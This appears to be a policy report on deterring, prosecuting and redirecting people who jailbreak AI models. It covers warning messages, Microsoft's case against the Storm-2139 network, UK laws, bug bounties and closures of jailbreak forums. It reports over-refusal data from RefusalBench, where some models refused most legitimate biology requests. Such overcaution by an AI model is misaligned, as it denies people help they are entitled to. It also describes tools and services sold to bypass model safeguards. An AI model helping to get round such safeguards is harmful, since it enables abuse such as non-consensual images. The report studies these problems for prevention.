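| Banners on decoy computers | The person is already trying to get past a safeguard | Many intrusions are automated, and a script cannot take fright |
| Messages on a decoy website | The person is curious and one click from the material | Visitors could believe that they were about to commit a crime |
| reThink on Pornhub | A large service responds at once to a forbidden request | The law on the material is clear and the penalties are severe |
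| Police advertisements | Many of the users are young and see the activity as a game | The message comes from the police, before the person has found a service |

The results for the decoy computers suggest that a warning could prevent many successes among people who are still experimenting, even if it only makes them give up sooner. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of success with each attempt and gives up after ten. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a warning makes the user give up after five attempts instead, the chance falls to 41%. The warning would do little to stop someone who has copied a working technique and needs only one attempt.

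The deterrent messages in Prichard and colleagues' trial and in the police advertisements could refer to the law, but a provider cannot honestly tell most jailbreakers that they are committing a crime. Someone who wants an obscene limerick is breaking the company's rules, and "we may close your account" is probably a weaker deterrent. The provider could truthfully mention the law to people who ask for child abuse material, help with fraud or, in a growing number of countries, intimate images of real adults, so the evidence from these trials applies best to the most harmful requests. For everyone else, a warning may work mainly by removing the excuse that they did not know the rule.

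Providers could quite easily test whether warnings reduce repeat attempts, since they already have the accounts, the logs and the ability to show different messages to different people. If 30% of users normally try again within a month of a blocked request, a trial would need about 1,250 accounts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 25%. A large service could probably find that many quickly. The researchers would also have to count attempts from linked accounts, because a warning might only lead people to switch accounts.

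### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Two months later it named four of them: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) describes them as central members of a network the company calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that some members created tools for getting around safeguards, that others adapted and supplied the tools, often at several price levels, and that customers used them to make images.

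Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, a paid service for businesses, and produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without consent. The complaint does not show that a court has accepted these allegations.

Microsoft accuses four unnamed users in the case of making intimate images of celebrities. It says three more, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained unlawful access but did not appear to generate anything that broke its content rules. It dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed, but kept the right to renew them. The company also said it was preparing to refer members of the network to police in the United States and elsewhere.

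The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. After the court unsealed the documents in January 2025, people in the group's channels speculated about the unnamed defendants' identities. One post linked to what its author believed was Yadegarnia's LinkedIn profile. Others published personal information and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed each other. One email accused particular people of stealing credentials and running a service with more than 3,500 users, a figure that Microsoft does not confirm.

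Microsoft sees this reaction as evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The members were clearly alarmed, and the suit threatened to expose their real names, which a ban does not do. Given Nagin's point about the reaction of friends and family, exposure could matter more to some of them than the damages. But their alarm does not show that they stopped, and Microsoft published no figures on how much abuse occurred before and after the seizure, or on how many customers found another supplier.

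About three months before it sued, Microsoft took the simpler step of cancelling and replacing the stolen credentials. It says in its complaint that the defendants would otherwise have continued using them beyond September 2024, and predicts that they would probably resume if they obtained more. If that is right, protecting customers' credentials is at least as important as suing the people who misuse them.

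In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the suit a positive move but was unsure it would matter in the end. The booter study supports his doubts, as it found that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, so a company can bring only a few. They make the most sense against people who supply many others, as the creators and providers in this case allegedly did, and very little sense against a hobbyist who posts a prompt for fun.

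### Which laws reach people who share techniques

Microsoft's complaint relies on several laws, including those on computer misuse, trademarks and racketeering. The most relevant to sharing is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that prohibits supplying technology designed mainly to get around controls on access to copyrighted works. Microsoft argues that its Azure software, including its content filters, is such a work. It asks for either its actual losses or between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, a total of $500,000 to $6.25 million.

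If the argument succeeded, it would apply most naturally to people who distribute software for entering a protected service. Extending it to a paragraph of text that any paying customer can type into a chatbot would be a much bigger step, because the customer already has access and a court might not regard the text as technology.

European law leaves a similar gap. Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, argue that neither EU cybercrime law nor the AI Act directly addresses the criminal misuse of generative AI. They think jailbreaking could still be a crime under national laws on unauthorised access, cybercrime or harmful material, depending on the country and what the user did.

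In the UK, criminal liability depends mainly on the harm a technique helps people do. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to supply an article, including electronic data, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud. Someone who sells a jailbreak expressly for writing scam messages could plausibly fall under this law, but a hobbyist who posts one as a curiosity would not.

The Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force, from 6 February 2026, offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult or requesting one. The requesting offence is relevant to request boards such as the one on 4chan. Separate offences cover people who make or supply tools for creating such images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on these offences.

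The broadest provisions concern child sexual abuse. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 29 April, creates or extends three offences that bear directly on communities of abusers:

- Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes programs, services and "information in electronic form", so it appears to cover adapters.
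- Possessing advice or guidance on creating such images. An older offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" did not cover guides to making realistic AI images.
- Running, maintaining or moderating an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, with a maximum of ten years.

The government explains its reasons for these changes in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, discovered that offenders were sharing guides to generating it. It also found an anonymous page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Making or possessing the images was already illegal, but possessing a model altered to produce them was not. According to the factsheet, the new offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise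 AI developers.

None of the three offences was in force on 25 August 2026. Under the commencement section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, they begin only when ministers or the devolved authorities set a date. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's note for police forces, confirms that the first set of measures, which began on 29 June, covered only part of the Act. Once the offences begin, the police will be able to act against someone who shares a guide without proving that they made an image. Nagin's evidence suggests that the offences' effect will depend much more on how often the police find such people than on whether the maximum sentence is five years or ten.

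Companies can also forbid sharing through their terms of service. In December 2025, X published terms that took effect on 15 January 2026. According to PiunikaWeb, they prohibit jailbreaking and similar methods when users intend to override safety controls. X can close the accounts of people who break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers someone who only posts a jailbreak for another company's model.

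In the weeks before the clause against jailbreaking took effect, Grok produced millions of sexualised images on X in response to plain requests, so the clause would not have applied to most of them. A broad ban also covers people who test models to report weaknesses, and their legal protection is a separate problem. Hardly anyone has reason to fear the rule if X rarely enforces it, but strict enforcement may drive away people who would have told X about a flaw.

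### The burden on innocent users

These measures all depend on monitoring, and almost everyone a provider monitors is innocent. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and some will avoid lawful questions if they think a stranger might read them. A mistaken ban can cut someone off from their work, and a mistaken report to the police can do far more damage.

A provider can reply that it makes far fewer mistakes by looking across conversations than by punishing people for a single request. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 1,000 persistently seek seriously harmful material. Its software flags half of the abusers' conversations and 1% of everyone else's. If the provider checked one conversation per user and banned everyone flagged, it would ban 500 abusers and 9,990 innocent people. If it checked three conversations per user and banned only those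 flagged in all three, it would ban 125 abusers (1,000 × 0.5³) and, on average, one innocent person (999,000 × 0.01³).

But this calculation assumes that the software's mistakes are random, and many are not. The software may flag a crime novelist or a security tester every week. If 500 of the innocent users have jobs that lead the software to flag half of their conversations, about 62 of them will also reach three flags, and a third of the banned accounts will belong to innocent people. More data will not correct these errors. The provider needs to have a person review each account before closing it, send a warning that gives the user a chance to explain, and offer an appeal that a person reads.

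The reply is strongest when the provider uses monitoring to relax its other safeguards. A company that can identify persistent abusers has less need to refuse nurses who ask about overdoses, so most users might get a more helpful service in return for some loss of privacy. That loss is reasonable when the monitoring targets fraud and sexual abuse, if the provider limits how long it keeps flagged conversations and who can read them. It is hard to justify when the monitoring targets obscene limericks, because they do less harm than the monitoring.

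## Whether safeguards provoke attempts, and how providers redirect them

Some hobbyists jailbreak models because they enjoy the puzzle, so a stronger safeguard might invite more attempts. Ordinary users who have never thought of jailbreaking a chatbot may also start looking for a way around its safeguards after it refuses a harmless request.

### How a situation can create a motive

Criminologists were debating whether safeguards provoke offences long before AI safeguards existed. In *Classification of Techniques for Controlling Situational Precipitators of Crime*, Wortley (2001) divided precipitators, the features of a situation that can make someone want to offend, into four kinds.

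| Precipitator | What it does | Offline example | Possible example on a model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Suggests the act | An open window | A screenshot of a jailbreak that worked |
| Pressure | Makes others expect the act | Friends who steal | Group members asking for a new technique |
| Permission | Makes the act seem excusable | "The store is insured" | "It's only a company's policy" |
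| Provocation | Frustrates or annoys | Equipment that keeps failing | Refusal of a harmless request |

Wortley also warned that obtrusive security, such as heavy locks, screens and dictatorial notices, could provoke committed offenders to try harder. He thought softer measures might keep people from wanting to offend in the first place.

Cornish and Clarke replied that provocations seldom turn an unwilling person into an offender. They thought a provocation matters most when it threatens someone's safety or something central to their life, when it keeps happening, or when they cannot get away from it, as in a prison. It can also push someone who was already close to offending into doing so. A chatbot's refusal rarely meets these conditions, because the user can close the window or try another service. Daily refusals of part of a security tester's work come closer to meeting them.

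They also pointed out that provocation is hard to distinguish from attraction. A rowdy bar may provoke fights, or it may draw people who like fighting. Similarly, a model's reputation for strictness may create new jailbreakers, or it may attract people who would otherwise have attacked a different model. The provider would see the same rise in attempts either way, but the total across all services would grow only if the reputation created new jailbreakers.

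*Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists efficient queues and polite service among the entries in Cornish and Clarke's "reduce provocations" column. For a model provider, the nearest equivalent is to refuse less often and more helpfully.

### Joyriders, speed cameras and immobilisers

Hayward (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, made a broader case against prevention that assumes offenders choose rationally. He accepted that it reduces a good deal of everyday theft, but argued that it protects much less against "expressive" crimes, which people commit for excitement, out of anger or to impress others. He wrote that some measures could even add to the thrill, since joyriders often see speed cameras as a challenge and graffiti artists admit to being drawn to the signs meant to keep them away. He gave no figures for how often this happens.

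Farrell (2010) replied in a paper that borrowed Hayward's title, *Situational Crime Prevention and Its Discontents*. He argued that situational measures apply to expressive crimes in many ways and that such crimes fit easily into the rational-choice framework, where excitement can count as a benefit like any other. Hayward defended his position in *A response to Farrell* (2012).

Joyriding, one of Hayward's own examples, is a useful test. *Elegant security* (Farrell and Tilley, 2020) reports that vehicle theft in England and Wales fell by 87% between 1993 and 2016. Professional theft fell by about three-quarters, while joyriding became "in effect extinct", so theft for thrills fell further than theft for profit. The paper credits built-in security, especially the electronic immobiliser, and cites supporting studies from several countries. A speed camera leaves the joyride possible and perhaps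 makes it more exciting, but an immobiliser stops the car from starting. Farrell and Tilley favour security that is on by default, takes no effort and goes largely unnoticed, which also gives people little to resent.

This supports Farrell's side of the argument, but some jailbreakers want only to defeat the safeguard, whereas joyriders wanted to drive and the lock was just in their way.

Whether a harder safeguard attracts those jailbreakers depends on how quickly the prestige of success rises as the chance of success falls. Suppose a hobbyist has a 0.5 chance of getting past a filter and values success at 4 on an arbitrary scale. The expected reward is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the provider cuts the chance to 0.1, success must be worth more than 20 for the attempt to become more attractive than before. At a chance of 0.01, it must be worth more than 200. Prestige may rise that steeply for the first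 person to break a famous model, but probably not for the hundredth.

More attempts also don't necessarily mean more jailbreaks. A thousand attempts with a 1% success rate produce about 10 successes, while 200 attempts with a 50% success rate produce about 100. A provider that worries about harm should prefer the first outcome, even though its logs would show five times as many attempts.

Research on people who jailbreak for the challenge gives some support to both sides. Inie and colleagues describe the hobby as a "limit-seeking activity", which is close to Hayward's account of thrill-seeking. In the 4chan challenges, some members reportedly enjoyed defeating filters, but by 2026 most image-makers on 4chan used models without any. To settle whether safeguards provoke attempts, a provider would have to publish how many attempts were made, and how many succeeded, before and after it strengthened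 a safeguard, but none appears to have done so.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Needless refusals are easier to document than thrill-seeking. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research questions and found that they refused, outright or indirectly, 20% of the requests designed to be legitimate. Across all the prompts, including riskier ones, three models refused only 0.6%, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the legitimate requests. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of those and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not rise with risk between these two groups. A biologist who meets such refusals might reasonably decide that the rule behind them has little to do with safety.

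Rules that seem arbitrary also give people what Wortley called permission, because they are easier to break with a clear conscience. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, who complained that they had received a violation "for literally nothing" or that the service had allowed the same thing the day before. Many of them accepted moderation in principle but wanted consistent rules, explanations and a way to appeal. The study also found users who treated the restrictions as "puzzles to be solved" and worked out together how to get around them.

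Reviews of AI apps contain similar complaints. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) found that content restrictions were among the most controversial subjects, and only 6% of users argued that moderation blocked too little. But people who write reviews are probably more annoyed than most users, and an annoyed user may leave the app instead of trying to get around its safeguards.

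The most useful record of what people do after a refusal comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, whose users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) identified 275,635 story requests in the collection, of which 43.5% were explicit, meaning that they contained sexual, fetish or body-humour content. The models refused about 23% of the explicit requests and 1.9% of the others. Most of the people refused wanted explicit fiction, which is far less harmful than fraud or images of real victims.

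After the model refused a sensitive request, 17% of the next prompts were the same text, sent again within two hours. That was about twice the 8% share after an answer. For the average user, about 36% of the repeats that followed a refusal got an answer. But resending the same text takes no skill, and many of these users may only have hoped to get a different result by luck.

Jailbreaks followed another pattern. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped prompts into series in which a user kept editing the same basic request. When a series contained a jailbreak, the first one was the opening prompt 83.1% of the time. Most of these users evidently brought the jailbreak with them rather than reacting to a refusal a moment earlier, which counts against the idea that refusals provoke jailbreaks on the spot.

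It does not rule out a slower effect. A user whose request failed a month earlier may have since found a jailbreak on a forum and used it from the start of later conversations. The models were also older, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini, and free access without an ordinary account may have attracted people who already expected refusals.

### Explaining a refusal or giving a partial answer

The best remedy for a needless refusal is to answer the question. When a provider has good reason to withhold something, it can still choose how the model withholds it.

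*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five kinds of response on 480 people, who made 3,840 judgments. Participants read a request and were asked to imagine having an innocent or harmful motive for it. They then saw a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related help, a partial answer or a full answer. The partial answer gave general information without details that anyone could act on.

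Partial answers reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. People liked full answers best, even when imagining a harmful purpose, and the imagined motive made almost no difference to how they felt. Two other papers fit this result. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reviews research in which brief denials frustrated people more than responses that informed or redirected them. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users either escalate or stop after a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word.

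The partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were deliberately vague and did not indicate that anything was missing. Users who do not notice a refusal will not resent it, but a nurse could mistake an incomplete answer about overdoses for a complete one. A provider can avoid this by having the model say what it is leaving out, although this may lose some of the benefit.

OpenAI changed its training in a similar direction for GPT-5. It had trained earlier models to judge from the request whether the user meant harm, and then to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with a technical question about fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered one version in full but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. Users can learn from such responses that rewording a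 refused request can work.

The newer method, called safe-completion, judges the answer. During training, the model earns a reward of

helpfulness × safety

with each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview that suggests where to get proper advice might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal.

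Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's users. Safe-completion made answers to ambiguous requests safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made the model more helpful. One comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training, which is good evidence that the method caused the improvement.

If rewording a request did not change what a model provides, users would have fewer workarounds to find and share. But *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched versions of the same task with different apparent intentions, and found that minor changes in wording still changed how some of them behaved.

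None of these studies measured whether a better refusal leads to fewer attempts to get around it. Zheng and colleagues asked people how they felt, and OpenAI graded answers. A provider could find out by randomly giving some users a flat refusal and others a partial answer, then counting how many in each group tried to get around it over the next week. It would also need to check whether the partial answers helped people who wanted to do harm.

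### Paying people to report jailbreaks

Providers can also give puzzle-lovers somewhere else to practise. A bug bounty pays for reports of weaknesses, usually more for serious ones. A red-teaming contest sets targets and a deadline, and awards prizes. A disclosure programme accepts reports but may offer only thanks. The organiser decides who may enter, which models they may attack, and whether they may publish what they find. Organisers often pay only the first person to report a weakness, and may require proof of identity before paying.

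| Programme | Participants | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invitation-only bounty, 2024 | 183 active | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | Nobody found one |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | $55,000, shared by four people | Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan's contest on AI agents, spring 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | $171,800 in prizes | More than 60,000 successful attacks out of 1.8 million |

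Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, so the prizes came to about $15 an hour, and 335 of the 339 participants won nothing. Money alone does not explain this turnout, and many people must have joined to test themselves, to gain recognition or in the slim hope of winning. This suggests that an official contest can appeal to hobbyists. It is less likely to appeal to a fraudster, who can earn money by using a jailbreak and would lose that income by reporting it.

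A confidential report lets the provider repair a weakness before others can copy the technique, so the technique may work for little or no time after it becomes public. But confidentiality can also let a company ignore the problem, so security researchers who report ordinary software flaws often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish. A deadline makes less sense for open-weight models, which the developer cannot repair after release. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge and planned to publish a set of the confirmed findings for other developers to use.

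One of the best-known jailbreakers, who posts as Pliny the Liberator, announced a jailbreak of the models on X almost as soon as they were released, instead of submitting it privately to that challenge. According to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), this probably affected his eligibility for a prize. In July 2026, however, he withheld another technique for private disclosure.

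Publishing jailbreaks had become riskier for everyone who used these models. Willison (2026) noted that a jailbreak of an Anthropic model led the US government to intervene in June 2026, although the company considered it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported in July that such findings had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours of its public release. A jailbreaker who posts a technique may now cause himself and other users to lose access to the model. That could explain Pliny's decision, but a single case does not show that private disclosure is becoming normal.

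Anthropic has since tried to make reporting more predictable. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a new programme for cyber jailbreaks on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, and a shared severity scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's capabilities, how many tasks they cover, how easy they are to weaponise, and how easily others could discover them. Bounties based on such a scale would pay most for broad, easy-to-use techniques, which are also the most useful to share on a forum.

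### Whether contests divert people or train them

A contest helps if it receives techniques that people would otherwise have posted in public, but does harm if newcomers learn to jailbreak through it and later publish or misuse what they learned. It may do both, and participation figures cannot show which effect is larger. No published study appears to have tracked what contestants posted afterwards.

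Police forces have also tried to redirect young hackers. Britain's National Crime Agency concluded in 2017 that many of them cared more about completing a challenge and impressing their peers than about money. Its Cyber Choices programme tries to steer them towards legal ways to use their skills. The Dutch scheme Hack_Right gives young first-time offenders training, coaching and contact with security professionals.

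The motives match those of many hobbyist jailbreakers, but there is little evidence that diversion works. A 2023 evaluation of Hack_Right was qualitative and could not measure its effect on reoffending. The scheme also selects offenders who seem suitable, some of whom would probably have stopped anyway. Unlike those offenders, most hobbyist jailbreakers have committed no offence. A police programme would be an excessive response to someone who got a model to write an obscene limerick, but providers can use a contest to make that person a useful tester.

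Organisers could measure the effect of contests fairly cheaply. If a contest had more applicants than places, they could choose entrants by lottery and, with everyone's consent, compare what entrants and rejected applicants posted in public over the next year. Publication rules probably matter too, because releasing the winning prompts while they still work teaches them to readers who never entered.

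### Legal protection for people who test models

Someone who finds a jailbreak outside an official programme may hesitate to report it, because reporting it means admitting they broke the provider's rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people for safety research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and to protect the same people from losing their accounts (a technical safe harbour). They also suggested that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who qualifies, so that a company could not shut out its critics.

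In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against getting around technical controls. It reasoned that many of the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. A provider can address that problem itself by promising not to ban people who follow its disclosure rules.

An abuser could claim to be a researcher. A provider can reduce this risk by judging what people did instead of how they describe themselves. It could protect only those who reported the weakness promptly, avoided making images of real people and did not pass on harmful output. It would still have to investigate some dishonest claims and would make mistakes.

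A company's promise also does not exempt anyone from criminal law. Generating child sexual abuse material may be a serious offence even during testing, so testing for that harm needs legal authorisation as well.

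## Closing or restricting the places where techniques are shared

Bug bounties and contests compete with sites where anyone can post a jailbreak and get credit for it immediately. A model's provider usually doesn't own those sites, so it can't close them or set their rules. Only the sites' place managers, or the companies they depend on, can do that.

### Who manages an online place

Online, a place manager might be a website's owner or the company that hosts it, according to *The Effect of COVID-19 Restrictions on Routine Activities and Online Crime*. Volunteer moderators manage a subreddit by writing its rules, deleting posts and banning members, but Reddit's staff can overrule them or close the subreddit. The owner of an independent forum doesn't answer to a platform like Reddit, but still needs a host, a domain name and often a service that absorbs attacks meant to knock the site offline.

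The layers matter because the nearest manager often wants the activity to continue. Unlike a bar owner, who loses money when customers fight, the moderators of a jailbreak forum lose nothing when a jailbreak works. They may remove spam or pictures of real people, but they are unlikely to remove the techniques that members come for.

| Step | Who can take it | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing posts or members | Moderators or the platform | One technique or request disappears, and the community carries on |
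| Hiding the community from search and recommendations | The platform | Strangers stop coming across it |
| Quarantine | The platform | The community is hidden, and visitors must click through a warning |
| Closure | The platform or the site's owner | Members lose both the meeting place and its archive |
| Refusing service | Hosts, domain registrars, payment firms | The owner has to find a replacement or go offline |

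Offline studies suggest that place managers are a promising way to prevent crime, but hardly anyone has evaluated them online. In *Utilizing cyberplace managers to prevent and control cybercrimes*, Ho, Gilmour and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 213 cybersecurity professionals, mostly in Singapore and Australia, to read one of four short descriptions of a made-up organisation. The descriptions differed in whether the organisation's security specialist looked for threats in advance and whether the specialist worked with a national emergency response team. Respondents rated how effective the organisation would be at tasks such as preventing attacks and recovering from them, from 1 (highly ineffective) to 5 (highly effective).

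Organisations whose specialist looked for threats in advance scored 2.84 on average, slightly below the neutral point of 3, and the others scored 1.14. Working with the national team raised the average from 1.78 to 2.39. Because Ho and colleagues assigned the vignettes at random, the descriptions probably caused the difference in ratings. But the organisations were fictional, so the ratings show only what respondents expected to happen. The respondents were also judging the value of their own profession's work, and only about a tenth of those invited took part.

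The experiment is even less comparable to moderating a jailbreak forum. Its specialists protected an employer's computers from attacks such as ransomware, whereas a forum's moderators oversee a place where people prepare to jailbreak someone else's model. Ho and colleagues argue that ordinary website owners and users make poor place managers because they can't see most cyberattacks. That is less of a problem on a forum, where anyone can read the technique in the post.

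### The closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the forums researchers had used to study jailbreaks in 2023. According to PiunikaWeb, it had more than 229,000 users, and a commenter on X said Reddit had given no warning. The notice that replaced the forum cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. It is not obvious how a forum about other companies' chatbots broke that rule. Some people guessed that the prompts threatened Reddit's data-sharing deals with AI companies, but Reddit does not seem to have confirmed this.

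The Star (2025) recounts an investigation by WIRED into people who used chatbots to turn photographs of women into sexualised fakes. One Reddit user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another user did so. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED pointed them out. A spokesperson said Reddit's rules prohibit intimate media made without consent, and that the company had banned the subreddit, apparently r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

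WIRED's limited tests found that basic English prompts could still turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini pictures. Closing a forum does little to prevent this, because people who can succeed with a plain request don't need a forum.

PiunikaWeb reported within hours that former members were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gave no numbers, and nobody appears to have published any since. The membership figure of 229,000 is not much help either, because many members may have joined to read a single post and never returned. It is unknown whether fewer people shared or used jailbreaks after the closure. The best measurements of what closures do come from forums devoted to hatred and harassment, whose members had different aims.

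### Effects on the site that bans a community

In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, which existed to ridicule overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) matched about 25,600 regular members of the two forums with users of related subreddits who had similar accounts. After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%. Members who stayed used at least 80% fewer words from a list of hateful terms, relative to their matches. Some set up replacement subreddits, but Reddit banned these or they died out within weeks.

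Part of that 80% was automatic, because the count included what members had written inside the two forums, and a good deal of hateful language disappeared with them. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026), a study of Reddit's ban of about 2,000 subreddits in June 2020, avoided this problem by counting only comments in other subreddits, before and after the ban. It compared former members of the banned forums with everyone else and found that the former members' use of slurs fell by about 20%.

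Users of the banned subreddits did not leave Reddit in unusual numbers, and the most active of them commented 5–10% more than before. For about a week they replied to each other more often in the remaining subreddits, probably to discuss the ban. They do not seem to have rebuilt their communities on Reddit. Di Lizia and Shevchenko could not follow them to other sites, and a list of slurs misses hatred expressed in politer words.

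The 20% figure is the better guide to how much a ban changes behaviour elsewhere on the same site, but it may overstate the effect of banning a jailbreak forum. People adjust their language to their audience, and slurs that won approval in r/CoonTown would have drawn complaints in a forum about films. Jailbreaks, however, are welcome wherever people talk about chatbots. Members of r/ChatGPT, a general forum, were already sharing them in 2023, so former members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak had an obvious place to go on Reddit.

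### Effects on newcomers

Reddit can also quarantine a subreddit, which removes it from search results, recommendations and the general feed. Anyone who goes to its address sees a warning and has to choose to continue. Existing members can carry on as before. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examined the quarantines of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, in 2018 and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, in 2019. The study used posts from the six months before and after each quarantine, along with 100 comparison subreddits for each forum.

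Two other studies followed communities that left a platform or lost the services that kept them online. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared 120 days of r/The_Donald and r/Incels (a forum for men who blame women for their lack of a partner) on Reddit with 120 days on the independent websites that replaced them. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studied Kiwi Farms, an independent forum whose members track and harass individuals. In late 2022, after a campaign led by one of their targets, several technology companies stopped protecting the site or carrying its traffic.

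| Community | What happened | New users | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/TheRedPill | Quarantine, 2018 | −80% | −52% |
| r/The_Donald | Quarantine, 2019 | −58% | No clear change |
| r/The_Donald | Move to its own site, 2020 | −30% | −55% |
| r/Incels | Move to its own site, 2017 | Steep fall | −73% |
| Kiwi Farms | Loss of services, 2022 | About −60% | About −50% |

The number of new users fell in every case. The table gives no figure for r/Incels because the estimated decrease exceeds 100%. The estimate is that high because the number had been rising quickly and the model compares the result with what it would have been if that rise had continued.

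The figure for Kiwi Farms is a rough calculation from Vu and colleagues' rounded counts. The forum gained about 1,900 active users in the seven and a half weeks before the campaign and another 1,900 in the nearly 19 weeks from its start to the end of the year. Newcomers therefore arrived more slowly after the campaign began, partly because the site was down for weeks. Vu and colleagues stress that the disruption attracted newcomers through publicity, and it did briefly, since searches for the forum rose sevenfold when Cloudflare, its main protection service, dropped it.

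The figures for the quarantines probably overstate their effect, because the number of new users also fell in the comparison subreddits, by 32% on average in one set and 41% in the other. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that the quarantines may have depressed these neighbouring forums too, but a general decline on Reddit would produce the same result. The two quarantined forums still did considerably worse than their comparisons. The study also can't show whether the warning or the removal from search had more effect.

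Losing newcomers would matter a good deal to a jailbreak forum, because much of its audience presumably consists of people who do a quick web search after a chatbot refuses their request. They have little interest in the community and would not look for an invitation to a private server. If they couldn't find the forum, it would save them no effort, so many would rephrase their request or give up, although fraudsters with money at stake would keep looking.

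### Effects on the committed core

Established members are harder to discourage. Neither quarantine changed how much misogynistic or racist language members used. At Kiwi Farms, the most active 9% of users had written about 80% of the posts. Roughly half of this group stayed, compared with 13% of casual users. Those who stayed wrote about three posts a day, down from three and a half.

The site survived because its operator moved it between domain names, built his own protection against attacks and eventually hosted it through his own company. Members used Telegram while the forum was offline, and most returned when it came back. The campaigners had lost interest within weeks. Vu and colleagues conclude that removing services one at a time is unlikely to work unless someone can also stop the people who maintain the site.

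Kiwi Farms lost Mastercard, Visa and PayPal in 2016, with no visible effect on the site's activity. Pressure from payment companies changed Civitai's rules in a few weeks, but Civitai is a business that needs paying customers. A hobbyist who runs a free jailbreak server for a few hundred members depends much less on payments.

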